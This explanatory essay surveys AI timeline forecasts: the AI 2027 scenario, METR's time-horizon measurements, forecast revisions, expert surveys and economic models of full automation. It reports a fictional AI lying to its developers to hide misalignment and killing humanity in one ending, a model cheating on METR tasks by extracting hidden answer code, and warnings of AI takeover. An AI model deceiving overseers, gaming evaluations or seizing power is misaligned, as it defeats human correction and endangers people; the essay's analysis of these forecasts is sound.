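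Tests of the newest model give some support to both sides. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release on 9 November and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1, an earlier Claude model, on tasks whose results can be checked. METR based much of this judgment on the model's strong performance in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, which is a small-scale form of AI research. However, METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

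## AI 2027: how a scenario arrives at its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario and one of the most influential forecasts of what happens when AI takes over AI research. It describes month by month how OpenBrain, an imaginary American company, goes from unreliable digital assistants to superintelligence by December 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, Eli Lifland is a highly ranked forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. The scenario draws on trends in computing and benchmarks, about 25 tabletop exercises, and comments from more than 100 people. The AI Futures Project, which produced it, has since revised the dates several times.

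OpenBrain trains its models mainly to speed up its own research. By March 2027 a model called Agent-3 can do all of the company's programming, and 200,000 copies of it match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. But algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because research involves more than programming. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

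| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best programmer's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all mental work in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
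| Superintelligence: much better than the best human at every mental task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

In AI 2027, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil late in 2026. By June 2027 most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful, and in July the company releases a cheap AI that is better than its typical employee. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying to them about research that could expose its misalignment, and the company has to decide whether to keep using it.

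*AI 2027* has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on because a Chinese competitor is only months behind. The American government uses the AI throughout the military and in policymaking, and has it build robots on a large scale. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a design whose reasoning people can monitor, and outside researchers help it build a superintelligence that serves a committee of company leaders and government officials. This gives the committee control over everyone else, who survive and grow richer largely because it happens to use its power well.

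The year in the title was the one the forecasters considered the single most likely for AGI when the scenario came out, but they did not think AGI was more likely than not to arrive by then. Their median was later than their most likely year because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a little sooner. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030.

### How METR times a task

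The forecasters dated the superhuman coder mainly by extending a trend in the length of tasks AI can do. For each later milestone, they estimated how long people would need to reach it without AI, then shortened that time by the speed-up they expected from AI. For example, a step that would take people four years takes less than five months if research goes ten times as fast. All the later dates depend on the first one and on speed-ups nobody had observed. The forecasters thought it plausible that the events of 2027 would unfold up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

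METR measures the trend by each model's time horizon, with the length of a task defined as the time skilled people take to do it. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

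METR then has each model attempt each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, a procedure that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One can write the curve as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is h, because when t = h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is ½.

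For GPT-5, METR found an h of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, which imply a b of about 0.8. Nobody knows whether the same curve holds at higher success rates. If it does, GPT-5 would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. In a note for METR (2026), one of the measure's creators estimates that measuring 99 percent horizons would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with errors in far fewer than 1 percent of them.

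A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and models are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success at a particular 12-hour task can be well above or below 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon grows

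The time horizon has grown exponentially since 2019, but the rate depends on where one starts counting. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With its earlier set, METR had found a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024.

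The longest time horizons are the hardest to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview but warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. Of the 31 tasks that METR thought would take people at least eight hours, it had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the others.

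Cheating can also spoil a measurement. In June, METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The model's time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In September Huxiu had given a figure of 12 hours for Astra, so estimates for a single model can still differ greatly.

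To see how a trend becomes a date, suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours and we want to know when one will reach 167 hours, a working month. The horizon has to grow 10.4 times as long, or double about 3.4 times. That would take about a year if each doubling takes 105 days, and about two years if each takes seven months. If we count from the spring of 2026, AI would succeed at half of month-long tasks by the spring of 2027 or 2028.

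An error in the starting point matters fairly little. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, as Kokotajlo also suspects, the doubling time could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

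A working month is still far less than the scenario requires. Its forecasters expected that by March 2027, AI might succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person years. In August 2025, GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes. That figure would have to double about 12 times to reach even one working year, about 2,000 hours. The scenario's date depends on the trend accelerating, because fitting those doublings into the 19 months between GPT-5 and March 2027 would require one about every 47 days, roughly half of METR's shortest estimate for the 50 percent horizon. If each doubling took 89 days, AI would reach a working year in the summer of 2028. If each took 196 days, it would do so in early 2032.

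### Why the curve might bend

The forecasters expected progress to accelerate partly because AI would help with AI research. They also thought the time horizon would grow faster than exponentially even without this help. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Such an AI would have an infinite time horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches.

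The blogger titotal criticized this assumption at length in 2025. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Twelve doublings then take 29 months instead of 48, and infinitely many take 40 months. The horizon reaches infinity after those 40 months whether it starts at one hour or one second, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve rather than on evidence about what today's models can do.

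The argument that the horizon must become infinite is also a weak guide to dates, because even if it is right, the curve could bend upward in 2027 or in 2060. METR tried fitting a faster-than-exponential curve to the models released between 2019 and March 2025, but a plain exponential fitted much better. In its January note, METR points out that changing only the assumed difference in difficulty between one doubling and the next can move the AI Futures Project's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

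The AI Futures Project has partly answered the objection by letting users of its model choose an exponential curve instead. With Kokotajlo's other settings from the end of 2025, this delayed the predicted arrival of automated coding by five years, to 2034. But with a doubling time of about four months, even the exponential curve gave a date of 2030. Kokotajlo still prefers the steeper curve for theoretical reasons, though he has said that relying so much on METR's trend makes him nervous.

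The forecasters also published a curve that contained an error and did not come from their model. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noticed that GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes was far below this curve, which reached four hours by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) later compared actual progress with both the published curve and a central run of the actual model. The 80 percent horizon had grown at 66 percent of the pace of the published curve, but at 104 percent of the pace of the model run.

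Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that they are. For AI, 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from three to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's time horizon estimates rose from under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years probably came from crossing the range where difficulty hardly rises, though this can't explain the growth since then.

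Kokotajlo's preferred explanation for the faster growth since 2024 was that companies had begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning. They could not keep increasing that spending at the same rate once it took up most of their training compute, so he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. The essay *METR Time Horizons* made a similar argument and forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November suggests that the slowdown had not yet happened.

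Forecasts can also be wrong because they are too cautious, as Cotra's was. In January 2026 she forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In November METR reported a time horizon of roughly a working week, which is close to her 80th percentile.

### Dates that moved both ways

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the scenario's model with a more detailed one that has three stages. AI first takes over programming, then learns what the forecasters call research taste, the judgement needed to choose and interpret experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. The first stage still relies on METR's trend, but the model also includes the supply of computing power for experiments and the effect of AI on the pace of research.

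With Lifland's median settings and a faster-than-exponential trend, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the programming. The old model had treated a doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of the growth rate, ignoring that ideas get harder to find. It also had a bug that overstated how much early AI systems would help. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff accounted for another year, the need for experiments for another, and changes to the settings for the last.

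Most of the five-year change thus came from correcting the model, and little came from new evidence about AI. Lifland's personal forecast changed less, from 2030 to 2032, because he had already allowed for errors in the old model.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events and found that, on quantitative measures, progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace they had predicted. The best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, when they had expected 85 percent, but OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of their prediction, at about $20 billion. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, they moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By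 July, with more data, they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 percent.

From then on, the forecast dates moved closer again. The table gives each forecaster's median for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
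| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to the faster trend METR had measured and the strong results of new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he made a judgement to lower the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a constant four months per doubling, that alone brings the date forward by about six months.

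In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to automated coding, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods. One extrapolates the growth of AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

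This endpoint is less uncertain than one based on time horizons, but the starting point is hard to establish. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold uplift, which is probably too high. The same calculation gives the spring of 2029 if U was 1.2 in August 2026, and September 2027 if it was 4.

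All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak confirmation, since the same people chose the settings for each method. Their individual forecasts remained very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and another 10 percent that it would arrive after October 2070. They also judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

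### Back to 2027

Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They announced on 10 November that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Their forecasts had moved years away from the scenario's date for a superhuman AI researcher, August 2027, but had now nearly returned to it.

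Lifland's forecast had moved furthest. In August his median date for an automated coder was January 2030. By November he expected AI to reach both that milestone and the harder one of automating research within about a year.

The forecasters used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
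| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from keeping only the simulated futures in which AI makes progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November, which discards nearly all of them. In August, before the forecasters drew the 1.7 figure from METR's estimate, the model gave a speedup that large less than a 4 percent chance even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three forecasters'. The date moved later when they kept only futures in which AI had also sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May.

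This surprising result is a reason to doubt the model, as Lifland and colleagues do. It is also a reason to doubt the 1.7, since the low end of METR's range implies only about 1.24. The forecasters also used other evidence, including Anthropic's automation figures and its employees' reports, but those come from the same company. So the forecast, which had depended mostly on a public benchmark, now depends heavily on what one company has told or shown outsiders.

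The other methods are less fragile, and some do not assume that AI will speed up research any further. A reader who doubts the February date can therefore still take a date in the second half of 2027 seriously. But each method extends a trend at most a few years old, and each requires someone to decide what level of research taste or automation would make human researchers unnecessary.

### From the test to the job

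METR measures how often models succeed at its tasks and how long people take to complete most of them. The forecasters have to judge how the trend will continue, what time horizon or uplift would amount to full automation, and how well success on the tests carries over to real work. Kokotajlo asked whether an 80 percent horizon of one month would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. The difference is about ten doublings, which would take about three years at METR's latest pace or six at its earlier one.

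METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions, little need for background knowledge, and results that a computer can check. METR compares the person doing a two-hour task to a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who knew the project well might be much faster. None of the tasks in METR's set at the start of 2026 required working with other people, although most projects that last for months do. The essay *How to game the METR plot* adds that many of the longer tasks were exercises in cybersecurity and machine learning, which companies train their models to do for their own reasons. Only 14 tasks were in the relevant range, so one or two more successes could raise a model's time horizon considerably. METR has since added many more tasks.

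METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found exponential growth in other fields too, such as driving and using a computer's graphical interface, but from very different starting points. Time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. If both kept doubling every 3.6 months, AI would reach a given horizon in visual computer use 19 to 24 months later than in software. If they doubled every seven months, the delay would be three to four years.

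Judgement is another weak point. As part of its November tests, METR had models design new evaluations of AI, which its own researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the forecast because designing evaluations is part of AI research, and a superhuman AI researcher would need better judgement than the people it replaced.

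The strongest evidence against the method comes from real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the benchmark trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. He estimates that on 1 September, the best model would have had an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's tasks. His central estimates for real research tasks are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. At OpenAI, the horizon on real work also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or the scenario would imply.

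Part of this gap arises because Naam compares against the best model available. When he uses estimates for the companies' own models instead, the gap shrinks to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Naam also inferred these benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR did not measure them directly. Real work may also include tasks that nobody could complete. If 15 percent of a company's tasks were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

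Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If the gap stayed the same, AI would reach a given time horizon on real work about a year and a half after reaching it on METR's tasks. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, the delay will be longer and forecasters can't derive the date from the benchmark trend. Anthropic, whose progress led to the November forecast, has not published comparable figures.

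AI could still greatly speed up research before it can do long tasks on its own. When results are easy to check, a researcher can give an agent twenty ideas to test and use the three that work. But a company that dismissed its researchers would need AI that could also detect that the other seventeen had failed.

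## Surveys, personal forecasts and the record of past predictions

The forecast for 2027 comes from a few people who work together. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of what AI researchers in general expected. The survey was conducted in the autumn of 2023 among people who had recently published at six leading venues. About 15 percent of those contacted, 2,778 people, took part.

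One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On average, respondents gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027 and an even chance by 2047. Another question applied the same standard to all occupations, and the average answer was an even chance by 2116. The 69-year difference makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reported a large gap in a 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers put full automation of labour 122 years away, much later than machines that could do every task.

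Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but suggest several. Before people answered the question about all occupations, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may remind people of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task". Some people may also have guessed when employers would use the machines, although both questions were only about what was feasible. The jobs they most often named as the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics, which are close to their own work and among the fields where AI has since advanced fastest.

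The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a certain chance of being reached, and half gave its chance of being reached by a certain year. The first group put a 50 percent chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. The 2047 date quoted as AI researchers' expectation is a compromise between these two figures. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes what the researchers knew more fairly by combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

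The answers about extinction have a similar flaw. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Other respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 percent. Failure to control AI is only one way that AI could cause this outcome, so the second possibility can't be more likely than the first. Both questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell from the answers how many researchers expected people to die out.

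Most respondents did not expect an intelligence explosion soon after human-level AI. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after it could do every task, and a 60 percent chance after 30 years.

### How the answers have moved

Respondents to the 2016 survey gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2061. By the 2022 survey, that date had moved only one year, to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

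The best source of newer answers is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes the project, which compares the answers of AI experts with those of the general public and of superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate at predicting world events. Many of the experts do not work on AI systems. Of the 277 who answered in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

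*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts of when AGI would arrive. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, and costs at most five times as much as human labour. The experts' median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

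Those dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Multiplying the conditional chances by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. The panel would also have to recognise AGI, and the dispute over GPT-6 Astra suggests that this could take a while.

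This is hard to compare with earlier surveys because the standard keeps changing. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, reports a 2019 survey that asked about machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, a lower standard than either of the later ones.

The panel has estimated twice, nine months apart, how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the spring of 2026 the experts gave level 10 an 11 percent chance, and most of them did not expect AI to transform the world as completely as *AI 2027* describes.

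Wording has caused trouble here as well. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23 percent chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but they had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest to reality. An expert who was sure that 23 percent of panelists would choose it would give the same answer while seeing no chance that most of them would. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected its report after readers objected.

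### Too early and too late

The best-known failed prediction is from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they were nowhere near it. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It had not arrived by 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029, and in 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045. Neither prediction can be judged yet, though 2029 looks much less eccentric now than it did when he chose it.

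In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it between 15 and 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like those that had already failed, which is a good reason to distrust a date that an authority gives without supporting reasons. But since 2022 many forecasters have moved their dates earlier by much more than the time that has passed, so the predicted arrival of human-level AI does not always stay twenty years away.

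Recent forecasts of what AI can do have more often been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress, including his own, which had been more optimistic than most:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems (Todd's forecast) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
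| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming (Todd's forecast) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon (median expert on the panel) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The time horizon forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. The panel began answering on 20 April, when the record was 1.5 hours, and METR published the higher figure on 8 May.

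The largest error was in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to need about 27 more years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that a survey of more than a thousand researchers in December 2024 gave a date of about 2054, if anything later than the 2023 estimate. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts did better. In 2025 they gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, but even they did not generally expect it the following year.

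AI also became good at forecasting sooner than some expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) cites a podcast on which Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. According to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), AI had equalled or beaten them on standard questions by November 2026. Such systems may eventually be more useful than prediction markets and the forecasting site Metaculus, which cover few questions and whose users, Alexander complains, keep exploiting the exact wording of the rules. But skill at forecasting elections does not show that an AI or a superforecaster can predict the date of an unprecedented event.

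Some forecasts have been accurate, and others have expected progress too soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI research was mostly accurate. Todd thinks company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, reports that only one of five settled predictions had come true by September. Elon Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably worse than average.

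Most of the forecasts that underestimated the speed of AI progress were about benchmarks or revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists was wrong. People who underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests have therefore not necessarily underestimated how soon it will replace workers.

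### How much agreement is worth

Similar dates from many people are weaker evidence if the forecasts share a source of error. Averaging partly cancels independent errors but leaves the shared error in place. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from something they all share, the average of a thousand forecasts still has a typical error about 71 percent as large as one person's.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to 2027, Patel announced that he expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible takeover within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes these and other changes of mind as reactions to METR's report on Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees with their direction but complains that people should have made a large part of the change months earlier, based on what the companies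 were already saying. He also points out that the forecasts were of different things, from AI that takes over research to the point at which human decisions no longer matter. To the extent that the forecasters were all reacting to METR's report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

The same thing can happen in a survey. LEAP found that panelists who gave high odds that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem often relied on one statement by the head of Google DeepMind. Their optimism turned out to be justified, but a reader in 2025 who counted each forecast as independent support would have overestimated the strength of the evidence.

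Survey results also depend on who answers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that of the 170 people who took part in a survey by Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI. The conference group had also been the most likely to reply. Forecasts from such groups are not always worse. The respondents in Epoch AI's study were not typical, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, but they were mostly right about the benchmarks. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the communities in which many people now expect superintelligence within a few years are closely connected but include people with impressive forecasting records.

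Forecasters may profit from their predictions. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), a former IBM executive, quotes *The Economist* on grand claims about AI that serve partly as marketing. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended his annual *State of AI Report* with the prediction "AGI 2027". He counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, he did not define AGI this time, so nobody can tell what would make the prediction wrong. Company leaders have an even stronger financial interest, yet by Todd's account their forecasts were closer than the superforecasters', perhaps because they see unreleased models. That access makes their forecasts worth considering, though their financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence.

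### Kokotajlo and Erdil

A disagreement between two well-informed people can be more useful than a survey average if they can explain it. On 27 November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, says they differ mainly on how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel puts Erdil's figure at about 20 percent and Kokotajlo's at more than 50. In the conversation, Erdil said "maybe" 10 to 20 percent over the next three years.

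Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep the feedback loop going. He thinks the evidence is too weak to support the claim that AI with fixed computing power and roughly fixed real-world data could improve itself by many orders of magnitude before the process fizzled out. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. After that, he expects research to accelerate so much that present weaknesses, such as the enormous amount of data a model needs to learn, soon disappear. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, which is much the same question on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ.

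Erdil is a sceptic only by comparison, since his median date for full automation is 2040, 76 years earlier than the 2023 survey's date for all occupations. The two men agreed that the gap between their odds was not huge, and that even the lower figure was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

There is no record of past intelligence explosions from which to calculate a frequency, so both figures are personal judgements, and the outcome will not clearly show which was better. Someone who starts with equal confidence in a forecast of 20 percent and one of 50 percent should become about 71 percent confident in the second if the explosion happens by the deadline, and about 62 percent confident in the first if it doesn't. The two forecasters' predictions for 2027 are easier to tell apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on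 Steam and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

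## Losing jobs and then influence: full automation and gradual disempowerment

Forecasts of when AI will be able to do every job don't tell us what would happen to the people who do those jobs now. Economists have tried to work this out with models in which machines can do all human work, including physical work. This is a stricter standard than the usual one for AGI, which a system could meet by matching people at every mental task, even if it couldn't lay bricks.

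Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing power is enough to replace a person, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Replacing a particular person may still not be worthwhile. An AI therapist, for example, might need enormous amounts of computing power to make up for the lack of a human touch, so it could make sense to use the computers for something else and leave therapy to people.

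Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics, can stay the same size while everything else grows. His main result is that computers eventually take on all bottleneck work, alone or beside people. Because the number of people is limited, any essential job that only they did would hold back the rest of the economy until the job became worth spending computing power on.

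A worker is then worth as much as the computing power that could do the same job. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Y is output, Q is the supply of computing power, H is the amount it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of it. Workers together earn AH, which does not grow, so their share of income, H/(Q + H), shrinks as Q grows. They receive half of all income when Q equals H and 1 percent when Q is 99 times H, although each of them earns as much as before. Supplementary work would not prevent this, because nobody can earn more from it than it would cost to automate. Restrepo writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

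Restrepo gives no date, but his figures allow a rough estimate. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ calculations per second, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. If AI needed as much calculation as a brain does, computing power would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold to match eight billion people. That would take 13 to 23 years if computing power doubled every year. More efficient AI would shorten that time, and nobody knows how much calculation a typical job requires. Still, on these figures, AGI could exist for years before there was enough computing power for it to replace everyone.

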